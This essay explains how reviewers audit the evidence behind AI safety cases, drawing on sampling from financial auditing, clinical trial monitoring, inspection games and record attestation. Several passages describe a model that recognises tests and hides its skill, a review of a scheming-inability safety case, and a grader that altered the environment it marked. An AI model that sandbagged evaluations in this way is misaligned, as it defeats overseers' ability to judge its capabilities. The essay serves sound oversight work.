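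In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes allow for less extreme faults. In their models, reliable studies make random errors, and biased studies favour a positive result without always reporting one. Repeating the same kind of study confirms more than using different kinds only if biased studies have a lower ratio of false positives to true positives than unbiased ones. That is unusual when the bias is severe, and in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* they conclude that the variety of evidence thesis holds in most realistic cases. Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, measures variety differently and also finds that the thesis holds in many models but not all.

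Claveau and Grenier call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb", which seems about right for an audit. A faulty grader is more likely to repeat the same mistake than to mark at random, so Claveau's version of unreliability fits the invented case better than Bovens and Hartmann's. Having the grader mark the same transcripts twice would expose random marking, but a biased grader would repeat its errors and appear consistent. To find bias, a reviewer needs transcripts in which she already knows that the model succeeded.

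### Common causes in evidence about AI models

Replacing the grader deals with one common cause only if the replacement is really different. If the grader is a language model, a second grader built on the same model may misgrade the same transcripts. Human markers are a better check if they don't see the grader's marks first.

Tests can also share a dataset. If E1 and E2 both take their tasks from one collection of old security exercises, both will miss any newer kind of attack. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar weakness in evidence about self-driving cars. Many hours of driving in the United States and Europe might give high confidence that a car can read traffic lights, until it reaches Québec and encounters horizontal ones with square lamps. More driving in the original places wouldn't have revealed the problem.

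The direction of the error matters too. If the developer trained the model on the test tasks, the model's scores will probably exaggerate its skill. That errs on the side of caution if the safety case argues that the model lacks the skill, but it is dangerous if the case argues that the model has the skill and refuses to use it harmfully, because the model may have learned to refuse little beyond the test questions.

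A model that can recognise tests creates a harder problem, because the shared source is the model itself. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, it could hide its skill in both E1 and E2. Both results would then be wrong, even if the grader marked the transcripts correctly and the experts reported honestly what they saw. E4 might not reveal the problem either, since testers can record every prompt and tool accurately without knowing that the model held back.

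The arithmetic is the same as for the grader. If there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests of this kind and hides its skill, the chance that it is capable will stay at about 4.8% or higher, however many tests it can recognise are added. The reviewer should therefore add to her list the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it would in use, and remove it as she would any other source. A third test helps only if the model is less likely to recognise it. Records of how people used an earlier version might work, although the developer would then have to show that the two versions behave alike.

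The same team may also have chosen every test. Even if the tests use different tasks, graders and testers, they can all miss a kind of attack that nobody on the team thought of. Tags would show that one team designed both E1 and E2, but not what the team had overlooked.

Giving the same evidence to a separate team can expose mistakes in how the developer interpreted it, and Bloomfield and Littlewood note that in some two-legged arguments the legs differ only in which team interprets the evidence. But the second team would still have only the original test results. To find out what those tests missed, a reviewer would have to let outsiders choose at least one test, preferably before they see the developer's list.

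## Choosing which records to check

A reviewer who knows which items the safety case depends on still has to decide which files to open. The version record (E3) is a single file, so she can read all of it, but the task suite (E1) could have thousands of transcripts. The safety case also depends on the grader, which she may have to judge from the transcripts it graded.

### Effect, doubt and cost

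A record is worth checking if the conclusion would change a lot were it wrong, if it has a fair chance of being wrong, and if the check doesn't take too long. A reviewer can combine the three in a rough score:

effect on the conclusion × chance of being wrong / hours needed

The removal effect will do for the first term, provided she scores interchangeable items as a group.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the version record is wrong, and a 10% chance that the grader has mismarked 5% of the transcripts, enough in this example to invalidate both tests. Either fault would leave the top claim unsupported, so the effect is 1 in both cases. Confirming the version record takes a day, because an engineer must retrieve the tested file and compare it with the released one. Reading a transcript takes 15 minutes, so the reviewer can read 32 in an eight-hour day.

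A day spent checking the version record has a 10% chance of uncovering a fatal fault. A day spent reading transcripts covers 32 of them, chosen at random. If the grader has mismarked 5% of all transcripts, the chance that at least one of the 32 is mismarked is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Since there is a 10% chance that the grader is faulty, the day has a 0.1 × 0.81, or about 8%, chance of uncovering a fatal fault. A second day of transcripts adds only 1.6 percentage points, because the first day would probably have revealed a faulty grader. The auditor should therefore confirm the version record, read transcripts for a day, and then check another record, such as the one of how testers worked with the model (E4).

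The 10% is the weak part of this calculation because it is only a judgement. A reviewer who halves her estimate for the version record will change the order of the work. She can at least look for warning signs, such as a record written weeks after the event or a file from a team that has made mistakes before.

### How financial auditors select what to test

Auditors of company accounts have worked on this problem for much longer. A large company may record millions of transactions in a year, and the auditor has to give an opinion on the accounts without checking every transaction. Most countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. The IAASB, the international board that writes the ISAs, has proposed new versions of its standards on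 audit evidence and on responding to risk, with comments due by December 15 (IAASB, 2026). IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of finishing them by the end of 2027, so auditors will keep using the existing standards for now.

Auditors look for material errors, which are those large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Smaller errors can add up to a material amount, so IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the sampling standard, has the auditor set a "tolerable misstatement" for each sample. This amount is low enough to leave a margin for errors that are individually immaterial and for those nobody detects.

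A safety case can have a similar tolerance. Suppose the developer's policy treats a model as having the skill if it succeeds in at least 10% of 1,000 attempts, and the developer reports 8%. If 20 successes were wrongly marked as failures, the true score would be 10%, so the reviewer can tolerate such errors in fewer than 2% of the transcripts. She might plan for 1%, to leave room for other mistakes that also understate the score.

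IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023) lists three ways to select items for testing. The auditor can examine everything, which makes sense when there are a few large items or when software can do the checking cheaply. She can pick specific items because they are valuable, suspicious, unusual or prone to error. She can also take a sample in which every item has some chance of selection. Only a sample supports a conclusion about the items she didn't examine. If a reviewer picks the 20 strangest transcripts and finds them all correct, she can't claim a 0% error rate for the rest.

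An auditor can combine these methods. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, she examines every item for which she can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, such as an invoice so large that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. She then samples the remaining items and projects the errors she finds onto all of them. If she examined every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and found overstatements of $3,000, she would estimate overstatements of $60,000 for the whole population. She then adds any errors she found in the large items, without scaling them up.

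The amount of checking also depends on what other protection exists. AS 2315 includes a simple model of this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error × risk that the sample misses it

Inherent risk is the chance of a material error if the company had no checks of its own, and control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to stop it. Suppose an auditor will accept an overall risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%, control risk at 50% and the risk that other tests miss the error at 30%. She can then accept a 33% chance that the sample misses the error, since 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) is 0.33. If she couldn't rely on the company's checks or the other tests, she could accept only a 5% chance and would need a much larger sample.

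A reviewer of a safety case should doubt the model's assumption that these risks are independent. If the developer's quality team rechecked the transcripts with the same grader, the team's approval is little reason to take a smaller sample.

The model can also produce a sample size of zero when the other risks are low enough, which international auditing standards do not allow. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 330* (2018), since updated, requires some direct testing of every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the auditor thinks the risk is. The same rule would suit a safety case, because the whole case depends on the version record and a reviewer who judges the risk of an error there to be low could be wrong.

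### How large a random sample has to be

If a share p of the records is bad and the reviewer draws n at random from a large pool, the chance that she draws at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, she needs n to be large enough that this falls to 5% or less:

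n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of records that are bad | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of records needed is roughly 3 divided by p. The size of the pool hardly matters once it is large, so when p is 5%, 59 records are enough for 10,000 transcripts or for a million. In a smaller pool the reviewer needs fewer, because she never draws the same record twice. For exactly 1,000 transcripts, she needs 57 records when p is 5% and 258 when p is 1%.

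In an AS 2315 example close to the first row, an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company procedure. If she finds no failures among 60 items, she may reasonably conclude that the true rate is below 5%. If she finds two or more, she can't reasonably conclude that, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%, because a population with a true rate of 5% would produce two failures or fewer about 42% of the time.

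A sample size chosen on the assumption that no errors will be found is too small if one is. A reviewer who finds one mismarked transcript in a sample of 59 can no longer say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the transcripts are mismarked. She would have needed a sample of 93 with no more than one error. The developer may tell her that the error was a fluke, but IAASA's sampling standard allows an auditor to treat an error as unrepresentative only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made her highly certain of it. The auditor also looks for features that the errors share. If she finds two mismarked transcripts and both came from the same week, it would be sensible to examine everything else from that week.

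Under the same standard, an auditor counts a selected item as an error if she can't examine it and has no suitable substitute for the test. If an AI developer says it has lost a transcript or can't release it for security reasons, the reviewer should likewise count that transcript as bad unless she can check the result some other way. Otherwise, a developer could improve its results by withholding the worst transcripts.

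If an auditor takes every fiftieth transcript for convenience, and the suite runs the same 50 tasks in the same order each time, she will read the same task over and over. Choosing transcripts with a random number generator avoids this. Taking every fiftieth transcript from a random starting point also works if the records have no repeating pattern. Either way, she needs a full list of the records to draw from, and she must test whether the list is complete before relying on it.

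### The version record in a pool of 1,002

Suppose the invented case depends on 1,002 records: 1,000 transcripts from the two tests, one version record and one record of how testers drew out the model's abilities. A reviewer who draws 59 records, with an equal chance of drawing each, will probably find a bad transcript if 5% of the transcripts are bad. But her chance of drawing the version record is only 59/1,002, or 5.9%, and her chance of drawing both non-transcript records is about 0.3%. She would have to draw 952 records to have a 95% chance of including the version record.

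If every record has an equal chance of selection, the version record is no more likely to be checked than a single transcript, even though it matters more. Financial auditors address the equivalent problem by sampling in proportion to value. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and examines the invoice each one belongs to. For example, to make 50 selections from an account worth $1 million, she picks a random starting point and takes every 20,000th dollar. A $2,000 invoice has a one-in-ten chance of selection, and an invoice for $20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

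In a safety case, the closest equivalent to an invoice's dollar value is how far support for the top claim would fall if a record were wrong. Unlike the amount on an invoice, this value depends on how someone reads the argument and can change when the developer adds another test. Removal effects also can't be added together like dollar amounts. E1 and E2 each have a removal effect of zero, but losing both would defeat the safety case.

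Shapley values do add up, so the reviewer could use them as weights. E3 and E4 have 5/12 each, and the two tests have 1/6 between them, which she can divide equally among the 1,000 transcripts. If she made 59 selections with these weights, about 49 would fall on E3 and E4 and only about ten on transcripts. If 5% of the transcripts are bad, checking ten gives just a 40% chance of finding a bad one. Weighting by value gets the two decisive records onto the list but wastes most of the selections on repeats.

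The reviewer can solve this the way auditors handle very large invoices. She first checks every record whose failure alone would leave the top claim unsupported. She then sets a tolerable error rate for the remaining records and draws a random sample large enough to test it. Here she checks the version record, the elicitation record and 57 of the 1,000 transcripts, so the total is still 59.

| Plan | Chance of checking the version record | Chance of finding a bad transcript if 5% are bad |
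|---|---|---|
| 59 records drawn with equal chances | 5.9% | 96% |
| 59 selections in proportion to Shapley value | 100% | About 40% |
| Both decisive records and 57 random transcripts | 100% | 95% |

The mixed plan does less than one percentage point worse on the transcripts, and it ensures that the reviewer opens the version record, which the uniform sample has a 94% chance of missing. It's hard to think of a case with a few decisive records and many ordinary ones in which she should prefer the uniform sample. If there are hundreds of decisive records, she won't have time to check them all, and she should probably tell the developer that the argument has too little redundancy for anyone to audit properly.

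She can improve the sample by dividing the transcripts into groups, which auditors call stratification. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 come from the tasks most like a real attack, and five of those are mismarked. A uniform sample of 59 would include at least one of the five only about 26% of the time. If she draws 45 from that group instead, the chance is 95%. The result applies only to that group, so she needs a separate sample to draw any conclusion about the other 900.

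Even a well-designed sample will usually miss a single extraordinary transcript. If the model broke into a realistic system once in 1,000 attempts and the grader marked that attempt as a failure, a sample of 57 would have a 5.7% chance of including it. One such transcript could defeat the top claim, so the tolerable number is zero. The reviewer can use software to search all 1,000 transcripts for signs of success, such as a command that gave the model administrator access, and read the ones it flags. Auditors call items selected this way "specific items", and she should keep them separate from the random sample when she estimates an error rate.

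### What clinical trials found when they checked less

Financial auditors have used sampling for decades, but their standards are based mostly on professional judgement. Clinical trials offer evidence closer to an experiment. Hospital staff copy details from patients' medical notes into the trial's database, and monitors then visit the hospitals to compare the entries with the notes, a process called source data verification. Companies used to pay monitors to check every entry, and researchers have since tested whether the full check is worth the cost.

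Sheetz and colleagues (2014) reviewed 1,168 trials in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. Staff changed 3.7% of the data after first entering it, and changes prompted by source data verification affected 1.1% of all the data. The monitors found few errors for the amount they read. The correction rate doesn't show how many errors they missed or whether the corrected ones mattered to the results.

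*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith et al., 2012) reports a more direct test, which analysed data from a lung cancer trial with and without the corrections from a full check. Most of the variables examined contained discrepancies, but the main result, how long patients survived, barely changed. The hazard ratio comparing the two treatments was 1.18 either way. The result for tumour response changed much more, with the odds ratio falling from 2.45 before the check to 1.67 after it.

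A death is hard to record wrongly, and the scattered errors in the trial's survival data had little effect. But whether a tumour has responded is partly a matter of judgement, and so is whether a model's attempt at a cyberattack partly succeeded. A reviewer of AI tests with limited time should therefore spend more of it on scores that required interpretation than on scores a computer assigned by matching an exact string of text. This is only one trial, however, and another might have had more damaging errors in its survival data.

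The best evidence comes from a randomised comparison in Germany called ADAMON. Brosteanu and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive monitoring or to lighter monitoring based on each trial's risks. Independent auditors then checked the records of 1,618 patients at 156 sites for serious breaches of good clinical practice. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site, but made no clear difference to the share of patients with at least one serious breach. Given the study's margin of error, it might have lowered that share by at most about eight percentage points.

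Auditors found at least one serious breach for 996 of the 1,618 patients, or 62%, and the share was high under both monitoring methods. In individual trials, it ranged from 18% to 99%. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that some trials had needlessly complicated rules that staff kept breaking, which monitoring could not have fixed. The study therefore supports replacing heavy monitoring with lighter monitoring, but it gives no reason to think that either made the records reliable.

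Current guidance follows the risk-based approach. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, finished its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* in January 2025. Under the guideline, trial sponsors should match monitoring to the trial's risks and concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most for patients' safety and reliable results. Sponsors can combine site visits with central monitoring, in which analysts look for odd patterns across all the sites' data.

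A trial's result usually comes from hundreds of patients, so one wrong entry has little effect. An AI safety case can depend on a single record, which favours more checking. The invented case depends on one version record, E3. The trial studies support sampling the transcripts, but they don't support sampling E3 because they don't test what happens when a monitor skips a record like that.

### Why a predictable rule is weak

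A developer that knows which records a reviewer will open has less reason to be careful with the others. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to follow the rules and another decides whether to check.

In a small example, a developer has to prepare two records, and a reviewer has time to check one. Preparing a record properly takes a day longer than taking a shortcut. If the reviewer catches a shortcut, the developer loses ten days redoing the tests. If she always checks record A, the developer will prepare A properly and take the shortcut on B, saving a day at no risk. If she tosses a coin instead, a shortcut on either record saves one day but has an even chance of being caught, so the developer loses five days on average. The developer now does better to prepare both records properly, although the reviewer checks no more than before.

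In general, a shortcut doesn't pay if:

chance of a check × cost of being caught > saving from the shortcut

With these numbers, the developer does better by being careful whenever the chance of a check is above 10%. But checking takes the reviewer's time, and she has no reason to check a developer that is always careful. If she stops checking, the developer has no reason to be careful. Suppose a check takes her one day and missing a shortcut loses her 20. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour when she checks each record 10% of the time and the developer takes a shortcut 5% of the time. She can do better by committing in advance to check slightly more than 10% of the records. If the developer believes her, it will always do better by being careful.

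Each transcript in the pool of 1,002 records has a 5.7% chance of being selected under the mixed plan. That deters a developer from taking a shortcut on a single transcript only if it would lose at least 17.5 times what the shortcut saves if caught. The plan deters widespread shortcuts much better, because if a developer skimps on 5% of the transcripts, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, but a random sample can still find them.

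Under the mixed plan, the developer knows that the reviewer will open the version record. This is harmless if it makes the developer take more care over that record. It becomes a weakness when the reviewer has misread the argument, or when items that look dispensable one at a time matter together. A developer that expected her to check only E3 and E4 could let both tests deteriorate. She should therefore keep some time for records that her rule would never choose.

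PCAOB's *AS 2301* also requires financial auditors to build some unpredictability into their procedures from year to year. Its examples include unannounced procedures, changes in timing, and tests of items too small for the auditor's usual selection rule. Unpredictability matters more when one evaluator reviews the same AI developer's models several times a year, because the developer's staff will soon learn what she tends to ask for.

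Announcing the sample late also helps, because a developer who learns on Monday which transcripts the reviewer will read on Friday has four days to edit them. To prevent this, the developer can give the reviewer a complete list of the records, with a digital fingerprint of each (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file), before she draws the sample. The random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls, so that the developer can't predict the selection and the reviewer can't be accused of choosing records to suit her opinion.

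Requesting records without notice can cause delays. Staff may need time to remove dangerous details from a transcript before an outsider sees it, and the engineer who understands the version files may be on holiday. A reviewer with only a few days on site could lose two of them waiting for permission. She can reduce the delay by telling the developer early what kinds of record she will want and how many, and naming the individual files at the last moment.

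### Who should draw up the list

All of this assumes that somebody has identified the decisive records correctly. The developer is an obvious candidate to do this because its staff know how the tests worked. An outsider reading the invented case could easily miss that E1 and E2 share a grader, which the engineer who set up the tests would know. The developer can also produce the list with less work, and once the list is in writing, it will be harder for the developer to claim that a faulty record never mattered.

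But the developer also wants the case to pass. It might list the records it is proudest of, or leave out E4 because nobody kept good notes. It could do this honestly, since people who have worked on a test for months tend to think it important. A separate safety team inside the company doesn't fully solve the problem. IAASA's evidence standard notes that when a company uses an expert's work in its accounts, being an employee always threatens that expert's objectivity. And if the developer's list determines what the reviewer checks, the developer in effect chooses where it needs to be careful.

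Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the financial auditor, rather than the company being audited, decides how to select items for testing. When she uses information that the company produced, she must also evaluate whether it is reliable enough, if necessary by getting evidence that it is accurate and complete. For example, if the company provides a schedule of its largest contracts, the auditor doesn't simply take its word that they are the largest.

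A reviewer who works alone, however, can list only what she finds. She may spend the first half of a short visit working out dependencies that an engineer could have explained in an hour, and still miss the grader. Safety cases for AI models are too new and varied for her to predict what the next one will contain, whereas a financial auditor who has seen 50 ledgers can roughly do so because most companies keep their books in a similar way.

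It is better for both the developer and the reviewer to make a list, and for the reviewer to decide what to check. The developer submits its list with the safety case, including the people, tools and datasets that several items rely on. The reviewer writes hers from the argument before she opens the developer's, so that it doesn't influence her. If time allows, she then checks every record on either list. There are usually few decisive records, so combining the lists should add little work. In the invented case, the developer might list E1, E3 and the grader, while the reviewer lists E3 and E4. Neither list is complete, but together they include every item whose loss alone would defeat the safety case.

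The reviewer should also ask why the two lists differ. If the developer's list omits E4, the developer may have another record that answers the same doubt, in which case she has misread the argument and the safety case doesn't depend on E4. Or its staff may never have considered that poor prompting could explain the low scores, in which case she should look harder at how they ran both tests. She should report the omission either way, because a developer that faces no consequences for leaving out a weak record has little reason to list it next time.

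## What checking a record can show, and evidence that was left out

A reviewer who has chosen which records to open also needs to know what each check can show. A file can be unchanged since the developer saved it on the day of the test and still contain a wrong score. Even if every file she opens is correct, the developer may have left out the worst ones.

### Following one figure back to the model

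In the previous section's example, the developer claims that the model lacks the skill, citing a success rate of 8% over 1,000 attempts, which is below the policy's limit of 10%. Suppose all the attempts come from the task suite (E1). The 8% appears in a report, whose author took it from a table that an analyst built from 1,000 scores. The grader produced each score from a transcript, and each transcript came from one version of the model. An error can enter at any of these steps.

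The claim can be broader than the report. For example, the model may have succeeded 8% of the time with half an hour per task and no internet access, but the developer left both limits out of the claim.

The report's author can also copy the wrong figure. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a check of papers written by AI research systems. One paper gave a score of 25.39 when the chosen run had scored 22.79. That score was a real result from another run, so a reviewer who searched the results for it would have found it. Reviewers therefore have to confirm both that a figure exists and that it came from the right run.

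An analyst can add up the scores wrongly, perhaps by dropping runs that crashed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found a double-counted cost in the figures behind two leaderboards for AI agents, and METR has found a miscounted survey answer in a developer's evidence.

Mistakes in scoring the transcript can be much larger. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe a program that could read only 44% of a model's answers to a truthfulness test and marked the other 56% wrong. In the invented case, a grader with this fault would make the model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when a safety case claims that a skill is missing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that altered the environment it was marking, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. That error would make the developer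 in the invented case too cautious, but it would be dangerous in a safety case that relied on a model being good at something, such as spotting attacks.

Finally, the transcripts may come from a system that differs from the one the public will use. The version record (E3) addresses this only if it covers the settings as well as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an unchanged model can pose a different risk once the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

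### Four checks

A reviewer can ask four separate questions about a record, and each needs its own method.

| Question | Method | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? | Compare its hash with an earlier one and check the signature | It was wrong when the developer saved it |
| Is it accurate? | Score the transcript again and recount the table | The developer left out other transcripts |
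| Is the set complete? | Compare the files with independent run logs | Some runs never reached a log |
| Does it bear on the claim? | Repeat the test under realistic conditions | Real users find a method nobody tried |

The digital fingerprint mentioned in the previous section is a hash, which the reviewer calculates by running the file through a public formula. A digital signature also lets her check that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Developers can't assume that their testing software adds signatures. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of three vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none signs its results.

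Hashes can also help confirm which model the testers used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes having a computer's processor sign the hashes of the model, the prompt and the marking scheme before an evaluation starts. An outsider can then compare the hashes with a published list without seeing the model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small trial of a similar idea in which the system rejected a forged result, but the trial used a stand-in code instead of measuring a real model.

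The reviewer checks whether the scores are accurate by grading the stored transcripts again, preferably with a different grader. Scoring the same attempt twice will also show whether a grader changes what it is grading. If it does, she can replay the model's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. Asking the model to try again wouldn't correct the old score, because the model might act differently.

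The check can fail too. One of the leaderboard errors came from a re-grade that rebuilt the wrong environment. Li and colleagues tried to test some benchmarks by changing how the answer options were labelled, but their scoring program never read the changed labels, so the scores would have looked reassuringly stable whatever the model did. Their fix introduced another bug, which they noticed only when they inspected the raw output. A reviewer should therefore try her method on a few transcripts whose correct scores she already knows.

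Repeating the test gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's files. She should compare success rates, not individual transcripts, because the model may answer differently each time. The rate will also vary by chance. If the attempts are independent and the first result was 8%, a second set of 1,000 would reach the 10% limit about one time in 20, so a repeat slightly over the limit doesn't prove that the developer misreported anything.

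Repeating a test exactly will miss whatever the original test missed. To find out whether the result bears on the claim, the reviewer has to give the model the tools and time that a determined user would have. She should also read the records of failed attempts, because failing an impossible problem is no evidence that a model lacks a skill. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that researchers using Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts, found such problems in benchmarks.

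A sound test result can still give only weak support to a safety claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at the stealth tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth it would need to cause harm in use. Even perfect records of those tests would not have made them strong evidence for the second claim.

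### Why a matching hash proves so little

Suppose an engineer types the wrong model version into E3 on Monday and the developer hashes the file on Tuesday. If the hash still matches a month later, the reviewer knows that nobody has edited the file since Tuesday, but she can't tell from the match whether the model version is right.

A matching hash does not prove that a record is complete. If the developer deletes 40 transcripts and then hashes the remaining 1,000, all 1,000 hashes will match.

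*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out these limits for records of what AI agents do inside a company. For each piece of evidence, Brömme asks people to write down the event, the property they want to establish, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions it needs, what it leaves open and the threat it guards against. In one example, a person approves an agent's action, and the company signs the record and lodges its hash with an outside service. An auditor can then confirm that the record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but can't conclude that the person had the authority to approve the action or understood its consequences.

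Brömme also suggests a simple measure of how complete a set of records is:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those events for which someone has found a valid record. The reviewer must get N from somewhere other than the records. If she uses the count of the 1,000 transcripts in the folder as N, C will always be 100%.

Suppose the log of the computers that ran E1 lists 1,040 attempts. C is then 1,000/1,040, or 96%, but the 40 missing attempts could still change the conclusion. If 24 of them were successes, the true success rate is 104/1,040, exactly the 10% at which the policy treats the model as having the skill. The reviewer needs to know why those 40 are missing before she relies on the 8%.

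Brömme has proposed this model but hasn't tested it. The model also leaves open who checks the auditor, which matters because someone can sign and hash a mistaken audit finding as easily as a mistaken test result.

### Evidence that a program can check

In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) built a program that tests some of these properties. They distinguish coverage, meaning that the records include every run the developer committed to, from sufficiency, meaning that someone can recalculate a result from the records. Records are sufficient for a claim if any two runs with identical records must agree on whether the claim is true. A score alone is usually not sufficient, because a correctly marked run and a wrongly marked one can have the same score.

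The program checked 1,392 records from earlier experiments with simulated sales in a hotel setting. It returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each claim. For the 600 records with scripted sellers, it reproduced every step from the seller's offer to the final profit. For the other 792, most of which involved a language model, it started from the recorded offer and matched every result.

Zhu and Chang considered 12 claims, such as how much the seller earned and whether both arms of an experiment followed the same rules. The final scores were not enough to check any of them, even with the transcripts, because both left out facts such as how much the buyer privately valued each option. The full record of each sale was enough to check six. Checking all 12 also required the plan for the whole experiment.

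Zhu and Chang also deleted 13 groups of fields from the records, one group at a time. Each deletion left at least one claim that the program could no longer settle. Without the fields that showed which runs belonged to the experiment, it couldn't settle ten of the 12 claims, while without the ordered log of events it couldn't settle one. Zhu and Chang had listed in advance which claims needed which fields, so the test shows that the program follows their list and doesn't fall back on a stored answer, but it doesn't show that the list is right.

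The program also caught all 11 planted errors and raised no false alarms over eight harmless changes, such as reordered fields. In a new experiment, the researchers registered a plan for 30 runs before starting, then withheld the last record. The other 29 records still formed an unbroken signed chain, but the program marked coverage as inconclusive because the plan listed 30 runs. All this added about 0.02% to the model's running time.

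One operator held all the secret keys in this experiment, so the signatures offered little protection if that operator was dishonest. The program also can't detect a run that nobody registered. Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict, from the written specification, the program's verdicts on the 11 planted errors, and it got only three right. This is weak evidence because they had changed the procedure after a failed first attempt, but an outside auditor might misread the specification too.

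### Adding bad news

A removal test covers only the evidence that the developer submitted. The invented case also depends on the absence of any sound test in which the model showed the skill:

(E1 or E2) and E3 and E4 and no contrary result

The reviewer can't remove the last term, because there is no item to take away.

Leaving out results can make weak evidence look strong. In the section on shared sources, one favourable result from a test with a 10% error rate left a 9% chance that the model was capable. Suppose instead that the developer ran five independent tests of that kind and planned to show the reviewer only one favourable result. A capable model would pass at least one of the five 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so the chance that the model is capable is 29%, even if the record the reviewer sees is authentic and accurate.

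She can look for this weakness by adding evidence instead of removing it. She lists plausible unfavourable results, adds them to the case one at a time, and reassesses the top claim each time. She then searches for any results that would defeat the claim.

| Added result | Effect on the top claim | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A third team got the model to break into a realistic system | Fails | Run logs and staff interviews |
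| Better prompts raised the E1 score to 12% | Fails | Earlier drafts of E4 |
| An older, weaker model scored 15% on E1 | In doubt, because testers may have held the new model back | Reports on earlier models |
| The experts in E2 finished only a few tasks | Stands on E1 alone | Session logs |

This addition test has no standard form, but it resembles a practice Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They want reviewers to consider a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false, partly because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour.

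The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote three countercases and also looked for facts the developer had not considered. Google DeepMind had argued that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They don't show that a model could carry out a harmful plan unnoticed, but they undermine the premise as Google DeepMind worded it.

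An addition test only identifies what to look for. If the reviewer treated every bad result she could imagine as real, no safety case would pass.

### Finding what the developer left out

The developer can make omissions easier to spot by registering its tests before anyone runs the model. It gives the reviewer a dated list of the tests, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the result that would count against the claim, and then has to account for everything on the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their own tests too, so that they can't change the criteria after seeing the results. However, a developer can still try ten tests in private and register only the three that went well.

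A full list of runs helps a reviewer find evidence that was left out if the list comes from a system that the test team doesn't control, such as the scheduler that assigns work to computers. The reviewer should ask for every run of the model in the period, including those that crashed or that staff labelled as practice. Brundage and colleagues also propose compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. This is more likely to reveal a hidden training run than a hidden afternoon of testing, because the testing uses very little computing power.

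Staff may remember tests that aren't on any list. The reviewer could ask the people who ran E1 and E2, separately and without their managers, which results surprised them, which tests they stopped early and which figures changed between drafts. If two people mention a test that isn't in the case, she can ask for its records by name. Some employees will keep quiet to protect their jobs, which is why Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting serious omissions.

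### How access limits what an auditor can conclude

All of these searches need access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the confidence an auditor can express to what the company lets her see. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Omissions the auditor could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents and key staff | Very few, as she mostly takes the company's word |
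| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked test results in the areas she samples |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant records, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

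They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, but the scale is useful even to someone who doubts their recommendations. At AAL-1, an auditor can check the reasoning and test the model herself, but she has almost no way to tell whether the developer left out a bad result. If the top claim depends on no bad results having been left out, she should state that she has assumed this.

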